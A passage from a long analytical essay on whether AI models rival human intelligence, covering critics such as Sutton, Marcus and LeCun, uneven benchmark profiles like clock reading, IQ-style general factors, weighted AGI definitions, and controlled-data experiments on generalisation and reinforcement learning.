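That describes pre-training fairly, but not the reinforcement learning that follows it. Patel pointed out that a model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after this kind of training. Sutton agreed that the model had, in some way, the goal of finding a proof. But he thought mathematics was a special case, because its rules are known in advance and a machine can compute their consequences. The physical world and other people's preferences have to be learned from experience.

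Sutton's other argument is about gradient descent, the training algorithm that adjusts a network's weights to reduce errors. In the earlier example, a network trains on sums of up to five digits. Ordinary column addition fits all the training sums, but so does a procedure that works for up to five columns and fails beyond that. Sutton claims that nothing in gradient descent favours column addition over the other procedure. When a network generalises well, he says, researchers have fiddled with it until it did.

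Sutton's "nothing" is probably too strong, since mathematicians have shown that for some simple networks, gradient descent favours certain solutions over others that fit equally well. His claim is also hard to test as he stated it. When Patel mentioned Olympiad problems, Sutton replied that a model doesn't need to generalise if there is only one way to solve all the problems it has seen. By that standard, solving a new problem with the only method that works would not count as generalising. Patel's next example, programming, was better because many different designs can make a program work. He thought models were getting better at choosing designs that developers like.

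Patel's worry is narrower than Sutton's. He argues that employees are useful largely because of what they learn on the job, such as a client's preferences or how the company operates. He supposes that a new researcher at Safe Superintelligence would become net productive within about six months. A model with fixed weights starts each new task where it started the last one, unless the software running it supplies notes. Sutton's "big world hypothesis" gives a general reason to expect this to matter. It holds that the world is so much larger than any learner that nobody can put everything into the learner beforehand.

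But Patel disagreed that language models were the wrong place to start. He thought training on human text could help them make reasonable first attempts, which they could then improve through experience. He argued that people also begin by imitating others, giving the example of Arctic hunters, who could never work out for themselves all the steps in catching and safely preparing a seal. Sutton called imitation a small addition to trial and error. He thought understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

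Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, judges models more as a prospective employer would. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he called the coming years the decade of agents, not the year of agents. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, noticed that Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern one would hire. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy thought agents mostly couldn't do an intern's work yet because they lacked both intelligence and context. Fortune (2025) reported that he also warned that many companies were exaggerating what their agents could do.

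Karpathy's standard covers everything a job requires, including parts that nobody thought to test, but a failure doesn't show what is missing. An agent may fail as an intern because it learns badly, lacks access to the right files, or can't use the company's software.

### Rules and the physical world

Gary Marcus has made a version of the generalisation argument since long before ChatGPT. In one of his examples, a neural network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, it typically gets the last digit wrong, while a person who has seen a few examples understands that the rule is "copy". Marcus concludes that a learner needs a way to represent rules that apply to any input. He has long recommended hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI programs.

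A network this small is very different from a frontier model, which was trained on many forms of copying and can usually copy an odd number without trouble, so the example is not direct evidence about current models. But it raises the question of whether they have generally learned rules, or have only had training broad enough to hide the cases where they haven't.

LeCun also thinks that current language models lack something essential, which is a model of how the physical world behaves. He argues that text leaves out much about the world, so a system needs to learn this model largely from sensory data such as video. It could then use the model to predict the results of its actions and plan. Sutton likewise wants a machine that predicts consequences, but he expects it to learn mainly by acting, while LeCun thinks it can learn a great deal first by watching.

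### Whether scale will help, and how soon a fix might come

People who think language models learn badly disagree about whether more of the same training would fix the problem, and about how soon a different method might.

Sutskever, Sutton, Marcus and LeCun all doubt that scale alone will be enough. Sutskever told Patel that training at a hundred times the present scale would certainly make a difference but would not transform everything. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". But he also forecast a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, because he thinks people prove that a better method exists. Karpathy is in between. In the passage quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he described the remaining problems as tractable but difficult, and said that "it just feels like a decade to me", an intuition from about fifteen years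 of watching other people's predictions.

Sutton has since become more specific about a solution. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an undated Sequoia Capital interview probably from 2026, he and Javed, his former student, discuss Oak Lab, a company they founded to build agents that learn continually. They still object to fixed weights. The naive remedy of updating the whole model after each new example damages what it learned earlier. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting, and Sutton says it is "totally curable".

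Sutton proposes a two-part solution. First, every weight would get its own learning rate, which the system would learn to set. Most weights would then hardly change when a new example arrives, so old knowledge would survive. Second, the system would keep adding units with random weights and retain the useful ones. An ordinary network has this randomness only at the start of training, and Sutton argues that it gradually uses it up and becomes less able to learn. He hopes to have a much better form of continual learning within the next couple of years.

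Sutton probably hasn't changed his mind. He says that he and his colleagues published one of the methods in *Nature* a couple of years earlier, so he already knew of it when he spoke to Patel. Javed did concede one exception to the complaint about fixed weights. The company behind Cursor, a tool for programmers, updates some of its models with data from their use. But each update pools data from many users, whereas Javed wants a person to be able to teach their own copy something specific.

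Sutskever and Sutton have money at stake, just as Altman and Huang do. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised 3 billion dollars on the premise that a different approach would win. Sutton mentioned during his interview with Sequoia, an investment firm, that he had talked to his hosts about investing that day. Neither is a neutral critic of the large laboratories, though their arguments may still be sound.

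### What each claim predicts

Sutskever and Karpathy gave these interviews in autumn 2025, before the current frontier models existed, so newer models can be used to test what they said. The predictions below follow from the arguments, though not all of them were originally stated in this form.

| Claim | What we should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet: skill can be bought with data | On truly unfamiliar tasks, models need much more practice than people to reach the same score | Models match people on such tasks after similar practice, without training on close relatives of the tasks |
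| Sutskever: models generalise worse than people | Training in one field helps much less in others than it would for a person | Gains carry over to fields that the training left out |
| Sutskever: developers train towards the tests | Scores fall when testers use a new kind of problem of equal difficulty | Scores hold up on new kinds of problem and in everyday work |
| Sutton: models don't learn from consequences | Mistakes return once their correction is no longer in the input | A model improves lastingly from its own experience, without engineers retraining it |
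| Patel: models don't learn on the job | An agent is little better after six months in a post than in its first week | Agents improve at a particular job about as fast as new employees |
| Karpathy: agents fall short of an intern | Employers still prefer a person for work that needs both context and judgement | Employers routinely give agents an intern's whole job |
| Marcus: networks don't learn fully general rules | Performance breaks down when a rule applies to inputs unlike those in training | Models trained on a narrow range apply the rule correctly far outside it |
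| LeCun: text is too thin a record of the world | Models trained mainly on text are poor at predicting and controlling physical events | Such models acquire physical skills with little further training |

The same result can be stronger evidence against one of these claims than another. If an agent became steadily better at a job by keeping good notes, while its weights stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against Patel's claim, because he cares about whether the agent becomes more useful. Sutton could reply that the agent had only acquired a longer input and would lose the improvement if it lost its notes. A high score on unfamiliar games would be strong evidence against Chollet's claim if the model had needed little practice, but much weaker evidence if its developer had spent months training it on similar games.

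## The view that no single scale ranks machines and people

Both views so far assume that "are machines smarter than people?" has one answer, though they measure different things to find it. Other researchers reject the ranking itself. Some point out that machines and people are good at different things, or that a test written for people may measure something else in a machine. Others think human ability is an odd standard to use. These arguments are largely independent, and some are much better than others.

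### An uneven profile

Researchers call the abilities of current models "jagged". VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) credits the phrase "jagged frontier" to Ethan Mollick, who used it to describe the boundary where AI excels and then suddenly fails.

The standard example is telling the time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with results on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks. The best model read 50.1 per cent of the clocks correctly, against 90.1 per cent for people. Halfbuilt (2026) identifies that model as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and reports that Anthropic's Claude read 8.9 per cent correctly.

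Newer models have narrowed but not closed this gap. The first row below comes from The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, and the last from Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026).

| When | Best model | Model | People | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 89.1% | 75.8 |
| 2026 AI Index | GPT-5.4 | 50.1% | 90.1% | 40.0 |
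| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% | 90.7% | 24.0 |

The human figure is rough because only five people took the test at its launch. Illingworth thinks the gap shrank because a clock face has a right answer and anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like. He has no evidence about what developers trained on, but his explanation fits Sutskever's suspicion that they train towards public tests.

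Drawing clocks is hard for machines too. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) reports that image models tend to draw clocks showing ten past ten, and that prompts asking for other times only partly overcome this bias.

The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Opus 4.5, an earlier model from the same company, had scored below 10 per cent in early 2026. Nearly all adults can read a clock, but very few could solve even one of those problems.

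Clocks and research mathematics are separate tests, and the best scores come from different models. *DynaPix* (2026) found that people's lead over models depended on the type of question even within a single test, which involved choosing the picture that showed the later state of a simulated scene. When the question specified how much time had passed, people got 83.3 per cent right and the best model got 27.3 per cent, where guessing would give 25. When the question specified an event instead, people did no better than the models. Only three people took part, on 59 questions, so the result suggests that the time questions were answerable but does not provide a precise human baseline.

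Models also differ a lot from each other. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four companies' models on the same eye charts, asking which way each symbol pointed. In their fast modes, GPT got 97.0 per cent right, Claude 76.3, Grok 64.1 and Gemini 43.0. More time to think raised Grok's score by 32.5 points and lowered GPT's by 3.7. Through its programming interface, Claude scored 98.6 per cent with full instructions and 50.1 per cent with shorter ones, a much larger gap than rewording the question would cause in a person's eye test.

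Nobody masters everything, as Chen and his co-authors point out, but human unevenness has limits, and intelligence tests rely on those limits.

### What an IQ score summarises

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests look unrelated. An IQ score summarises this pattern. Psychologists use factor analysis to find the single number per person, called the general factor, that explains the most variation in people's scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that this factor typically explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in human samples. Because the abilities go together, a psychologist can use an hour of puzzles to predict, imperfectly, how someone would do on tests they never took.

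Scores on different tests also rise together across language models, even more strongly than they do across people. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained 66 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found 90 per cent across 19 models and five benchmarks. Language models therefore do have a general factor, at least on the tests in common use.

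The factor's meaning is much less clear. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that models aren't a sample from a natural population. Engineers design each one to beat its predecessors, train it on much the same text as its rivals, and tune it for well-known benchmarks. If children aged from four to sixteen took ten tests, their scores would rise together very neatly, because older children do better at nearly everything. That pattern would reveal more about growing up than about what the tests measure.

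The same paper suggests that the pattern is weakening. On four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. The later group had four models, far too few to confirm a change. The choice of tests also matters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work that found separate factors for language modelling and reasoning.

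A strong general factor also does not measure how models compare with people. Suppose every model's clock score were half its mathematics score. The two scores would be perfectly correlated across models, and one factor would explain all the variation in both, but a model that scored 98 per cent in mathematics would still misread about half the clocks.

An "AI IQ of 145" is therefore weak evidence of general ability. IQ tests place people on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in 740 scores 145 or more. A model with that score has answered as many questions correctly as such a person would. The person is probably good at other things too, because psychologists have measured how abilities go together in people. Nobody has shown that the same links hold in machines, and the clock results suggest that some don't.

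The questions may not test the same ability in a model as in a person. Repeating a list of digits strains a person's memory, but a model still has the digits in its input. Published puzzles may also be in its training data. An IQ score can still help compare two models tested under the same conditions, and it does show some skill at that type of puzzle. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their own factor artificial general intelligence, partly because that would require evidence from spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

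### Ten scores in place of one

Testers who distrust a single score can report several. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose many co-authors include Gary Marcus, divides the mind into ten abilities. It follows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of factor analysis. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means a system matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

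| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could learn and retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers often hide such gaps with workarounds, such as feeding a model very long inputs to make up for its lack of long-term memory. The scores are also getting old, and judging by the clock results, a current model would probably do better on visual processing.

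"A Definition of AGI" gives every ability the same weight to reward breadth, but acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. It also says the total could be misleading, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. It recommends reporting the score for each ability as well as the total.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the psychological theory anchors the list of abilities, but the measure's designers choose the weights and the rule for combining them, so the total doesn't inherit all of the theory's stability. The list also reflects a choice, since according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and his co-authors left out six physical or sensory domains that belong to the human model. By contrast, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensorimotor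 ability half the weight in its own measure of generality.

GPT-5's profile shows how much this matters. With equal weights it scores 57 per cent. Now suppose a university cares mainly about what exams test. It gives 30 per cent each to knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and shares the last 10 per cent equally among the other seven abilities, on which GPT-5 averages 0.4 out of 1:

0.3 × (0.9 + 1 + 1) + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.91

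A robotics firm might instead give half the weight to physical skill. GPT-5 has no body, so suppose it scores zero there:

0.5 × 0.57 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.285

| Weighting | Score | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly exam subjects | 91% | Close to human level |
| Ten equal abilities | 57% | A little over halfway |
| Half physical skill | 28.5% | Nowhere near |

The arithmetic is right in all three cases, and each weighting suits some purpose. The ten-point cap is also a choice, and it gives a model no credit for being better at mathematics than an educated adult. If GPT-5 could earn 60 points in mathematics, it would still remember nothing, but its equal-weight total would be 107, which is above the human mark.

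The ranking depends on the weights unless one side is at least as good at everything. If a model matched people on all ten abilities and on physical skill, any weighting would put it at or above the human level. The case against a single ranking therefore depends on the current profiles of models and people, and future models could undermine it.

### Bodies and meaning

Leaving physical skill off the list assumes that thinking can be measured apart from it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions this in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists the idea that intelligence is all in the brain as one of four fallacies in AI research. She draws on research on embodied cognition, which holds that people build even abstract concepts out of sensing and moving. We "grasp" an idea, for instance, and call a friendly person "warm". If this view is right,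 human reasoning cannot be cleanly separated from physical skill and scored on its own.

This argument is about people, and machines may be built differently. Models have reached research-level mathematics without bodies, which counts against any strong claim that abstract thought needs one. Mitchell could answer that the models are trained on text by people with bodies, so they benefit indirectly from physical experience. If so, models should have trouble with things people have written little about, such as how much force it takes to open a stuck jar.

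In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make the more radical argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the link between those forms and something outside language, including what a speaker intends.

They illustrate this with a story about two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages, although it has never seen anything they describe. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus gives no useful help.

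The story has held up poorly as a prediction about chatbots, since current models have been trained on a great deal of text about bears and can give sensible advice. The argument also covers only systems that learn from form alone, so it no longer clearly applies to the many models that also train on pictures and the results of running code. Its claim about understanding is harder to dismiss, because a useful answer doesn't prove that a model means anything by it. If Bender is right, calling a model smarter than a person is a mistake, like calling an encyclopaedia well read. But that gives no reason to expect the model's answers to be worse, and we can still compare them with people's.

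### Whether human intelligence is general

Some critics reject human ability as the standard for comparison. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including LeCun, argue that human generality is an illusion (2026). They say that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that play far better are not especially hard to write.

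Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The reply is correct but proves less than it seems to. Most of those possible problems are like memorising a random table with a trillion entries, and no machine can handle more than a tiny fraction of them either. People can do a large share of the tasks that anyone has a use for. Chess even counts partly in their favour, since evolution never prepared them for it, and they invented the game and then wrote the programs that beat them. Chess does show that the best human performance can be far below what is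 possible, so "human level" is a misleading term for an upper limit.

Goldfeder and his co-authors would still measure AI, judging it by how fast it learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency. They restrict this to useful tasks but don't define "useful", so somebody still has to decide which tasks count and how much weight each gets.

### Whether the view can be tested

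A sceptic may object that if nobody can rank machines against people, no result could count for or against a claim about machine intelligence. The objection applies to some versions of the view. If Bender's argument concerns only meaning, and not the quality of the answers, no test score bears on it. Test scores also can't refute a critic who finds a new missing ability each time a model masters the last one.

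The objection doesn't refute most of the view, because people and machines can still be compared on specific abilities without an overall ranking. For example, the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol Max reads clocks less accurately than five testers did is either true or false. Anyone who wants an overall verdict can choose which abilities to count and how to weight them, and publish those choices before the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also recommends disclosing such choices.

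If no single scale ranks machines and people, each should remain better than the other at some things as models improve, and a model's scores on human tests should be a poor guide to what else it can do. A model that matched or beat people at everything on a list drawn up in advance would be strong evidence against this view.

### Questions of fact that divide the three views

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as intelligence, which no experiment will settle. The three views also lead to different expectations about what machines can do. People who think models match us expect mostly favourable answers to the questions below, while people who think models learn badly expect mostly unfavourable ones, especially to the first four. Those who reject the ranking expect the answers to vary so much that knowing one is little help in guessing the next.

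1. When researchers know exactly what a model trained on, does it learn rules that work beyond those examples?
2. Can frontier models apply rules, or write in programming languages, that their training barely covered?
3. Can a model work out the rules of an unfamiliar game that comes without instructions?
4. How much practice does it need compared with a person, and does it keep what it learned once its notes are gone?
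5. Have models produced results that were new to human knowledge, and how much of the work did people do?
6. Does skill with text and pictures carry over to the physical world? Chen and his co-authors could accept a "no" here, since they don't think intelligence requires a body, but Mitchell could not treat it as a side issue.
7. Can models judge well among people who have mixed motives and don't say everything they know?

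## Experiments in which the training data is known

Outsiders can rarely prove that a problem was new to a frontier model, because its developer keeps the training data secret. Some researchers get around this by inventing the data. They either train a small network on it from scratch or continue training an existing model on it (fine-tuning). They can then leave out something specific and test whether the model copes without it. However, most of these models are tiny by current standards, with thousands to a few billion weights.

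### Letter puzzles

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues built puzzles from two operations on strings of letters. "Replace" swaps each letter for the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Rotate" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem requires two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer.

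When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training, the models got everything right. The results were very different when both operations were familiar but the pair was new:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Working correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except rotate–rotate | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except replace–replace | Replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
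| Replace–rotate only | Rotate–replace | 0% | 100% |
| Rotate–replace only | Replace–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the top row, the model rotated correctly and then apparently replaced. This would fit its training, in which "replace" always followed an opening "rotate". In the bottom rows, it wrote out the steps of the pair it knew but still got the right answer, because the two operations give the same result in either order (APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways). Correct working therefore did not guarantee a correct answer, or the reverse.

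Models also did worse when the length or format of the puzzles changed. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to produce four. Models trained on puzzles with a fixed number of steps failed when that number changed. Inserting a single meaningless token into the question lowered accuracy. The results were similar for networks with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and for two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, that the team fine-tuned on the puzzles.

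Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem, which adds less than it seems to. Leaving out a small term for sample size, it states that

test error ≤ training error + 2*B* × Δ

where *B* is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ measures how different the test problems are from the training problems, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). But this is only an upper limit. If the test consists entirely of held-out pairs, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, or twice the worst error possible. Perfect success and total failure both satisfy it, so the case rests on the experiments.

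Fine-tuning also repaired the failures quickly, even when only about 0.015 per cent of the examples used the unseen operations. Zhao and colleagues take this as more evidence that models need to have seen similar patterns. That seems right, but two operations give a model very little to learn from. Training on only three pairs of them does little to make a model treat the operations as separate parts that it can recombine.

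### More varied data

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (November 2026), Melody Li and Taylor Webb tested how much variety matters. They trained networks with about 90 million weights on short sequences that follow one of two rules. After "cup pen cup, dog hat", the right continuation is "dog", because the third item repeats the first. After "cup pen pen, dog hat", it is "hat", because the third item repeats the second. The real sequences used arbitrary tokens instead of words.

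To see whether a network had learned the rule or only which tokens usually go where, Li and Webb altered its internal activity while it worked. They replaced the pattern that seemed to represent one role with the pattern for the other. If the network relies on abstract roles, its answer should flip to the one the opposite rule would give. The answer never flipped with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, flipped 5 per cent of the time with 100, and nearly always flipped with 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the 100-token figure to 95 per cent.

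The role-reversal test described earlier showed the same effect. In its strictest version, every token had filled only one role during training. Networks with a 100-token vocabulary failed this version although they had mastered the ordinary problems, while networks with a larger vocabulary passed.

This bears on Marcus's claim that a learner needs a way to represent rules that apply to any input. Li and Webb's networks seem to have acquired one from varied data, without anyone building it in. Even a plainer network with 17 million weights acquired one, though it needed about twice as many training steps. It lacked attention, the component language models use to relate tokens in different positions.

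The tests changed the tokens and their roles but kept the same rules, so a network that learned ten rules might still fail on an eleventh. Some networks with small vocabularies first solved the task from token statistics, and developed the rule-like mechanism only after much more training. A failure at one point in training therefore doesn't prove that a network will never learn the rule. The letter puzzles are worth repeating with hundreds of operations and longer training.

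### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

However, a lot of data is not always enough. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network of 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different simulated solar system. The network predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

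Newton's law explains such orbits by a force proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where the *m*'s are the masses of the sun and the planet and *r* is the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, the team fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which it did badly. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. The program found five different formulas, all nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't include the distance. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

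Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal moves. When the team fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but the same moves were legal on it. The network had kept track of as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the set-up of the orbit experiment. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead and varied how many past positions the network was given. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly. With only two, they could read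 the force instead, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.999.

Some school physics explains why two positions make such a difference. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)<sup>2</sup> × acceleration.

A network that sees a planet's last two positions has everything it needs to calculate the next one except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. It can hardly predict well without working out the force. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which gave more accurate long-range predictions.

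Liu and colleagues showed that a standard network can represent Newtonian forces, so Vafa's result doesn't show a fixed limit. But they knew the law and chose the restriction that leads to it, which nobody could do for an undiscovered law. Their test was also easier. It showed that the force can be read from the network's activity, but not that the network would use it in a new task, which is what Vafa's team had tested. Kepler also described the ellipses without finding the law of gravity, and nobody thinks he was unintelligent because of that. The safer conclusion is that near-perfect prediction on one task reveals very little about what a model will do on a related one.

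### A fact in the input and a fact in the weights

How well a model generalises also depends on where it gets its information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave the same invented facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial Google model of undisclosed size, in two ways. They either fine-tuned the model on the facts, which changes its weights, or put all the facts in its input.

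One set of facts described imaginary celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For the celebrities in the test, the training sentences always gave the name before the description. The test gave the description, and the model had to pick the name from four. Without fine-tuning or the sentences in its input, the model scored about 25 per cent, the same as guessing, which suggests that the facts were new to it. With the sentences in its input, it was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning on them instead, it was almost never right. It did worse than guessing because it tended to pick names that it had been trained to produce at the end of a sentence, and the right names had appeared only at the beginning.

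The gap was smaller on a dataset that described 110 categories of animals and objects under nonsense names, with many overlapping facts. Fine-tuning alone did somewhat better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because the answer could also be worked out from other facts. When the training material gave only a category's parent and the test asked for everything that followed from it, both methods did poorly.

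Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a model write out the reversals and other consequences of the training sentences, then adding these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then worked as well as in-context learning, and often better. The additions only spelled out what the original sentences implied.

Whether Gemini could infer that B is A from the fact that A is B therefore depended on how it received the fact. It could when the fact was in its prompt, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't store the fact in a form that it could use both ways. A critic and a defender could thus test the same model on the same fact and reach opposite conclusions. The finding also matters for anyone who hopes that models will learn on the job through simple weight updates. However, it comes from one 2024 model, and the team did not test models trained to reason step by step.

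This result also casts some doubt on the letter-puzzle study's findings about larger models. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned those models on the puzzles, and fine-tuning generalised worse in this comparison. The models' failures may reflect the limits of narrow fine-tuning more than what they could do if their input clearly explained the two operations.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

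None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

To separate the two, they use a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

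pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts has a pass@1 of 2 per cent, but a pass@256 of 1 − 0.98<sup>256</sup>, or 99.4 per cent. Now take a test with two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves one in 30 per cent of attempts and the other in 2 per cent. Afterwards it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and the second never. Its average scores are:

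| Attempts allowed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training nearly tripled the score on one attempt and halved the number of problems that the model could solve at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in real models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was 1, but their starting models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight starting model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

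A model that guesses 256 times will sometimes be right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working by hand for the hardest problems that the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The untrained model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25. The pattern was the same for programs, which are very hard to get right by guessing because they have to pass a series of tests. The team concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already available in the originals. Part of the evidence is thin, because they tested only two problems when measuring how likely the original model was to produce the trained model's solutions.

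There is a simple reason to expect such a limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that a common training algorithm judges each attempt against others at the same problem:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ spread of the group's scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future. If every attempt fails, all the scores and their average are zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail in 85 per cent of cases. The model therefore usually learns nothing from the hardest problems, although it has the most to learn from them.

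Cai and colleagues raised this limit by using worked solutions from an outside teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models of about 8 billion weights, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. This shows that the limit can be raised, but not that reinforcement learning alone can raise it, because the models also learned from the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's solutions extended what a model could solve.

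Others think the original experiments were too short or too narrow. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) cites a 2025 reply arguing that long training across diverse fields does expand what a model can do. Its own analysis interprets the crossing curves as a sign of how training shifts probability between problems, not of an absolute ceiling. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), likewise finds that how severe the limit is depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training. It also cites work in which reasoning learned on checkable problems helped much less with general questions, roughly as Sutskever would predict.

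The newest study, Bangera and Gupta's *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), found in November that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model already had the knowledge. That is clearly true for most of the problems, but the rise in pass@256 counts as a small gain in ability by Yue's own test. Their better evidence comes from planting mistakes in worked solutions and checking how well they could detect them from the model's activity at 13 points in training. Detection hardly changed, so the model doesn't seem to have formed a clearer representation of mistakes.

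"Already there" is also ambiguous. A language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so in a sense every proof is in the model before training starts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would find the answer given an astronomical number of attempts, so they allow at most about a thousand. But if training raised the success rate on a problem from one attempt in a billion to one in two, it would be odd to say that the model had learned nothing new.

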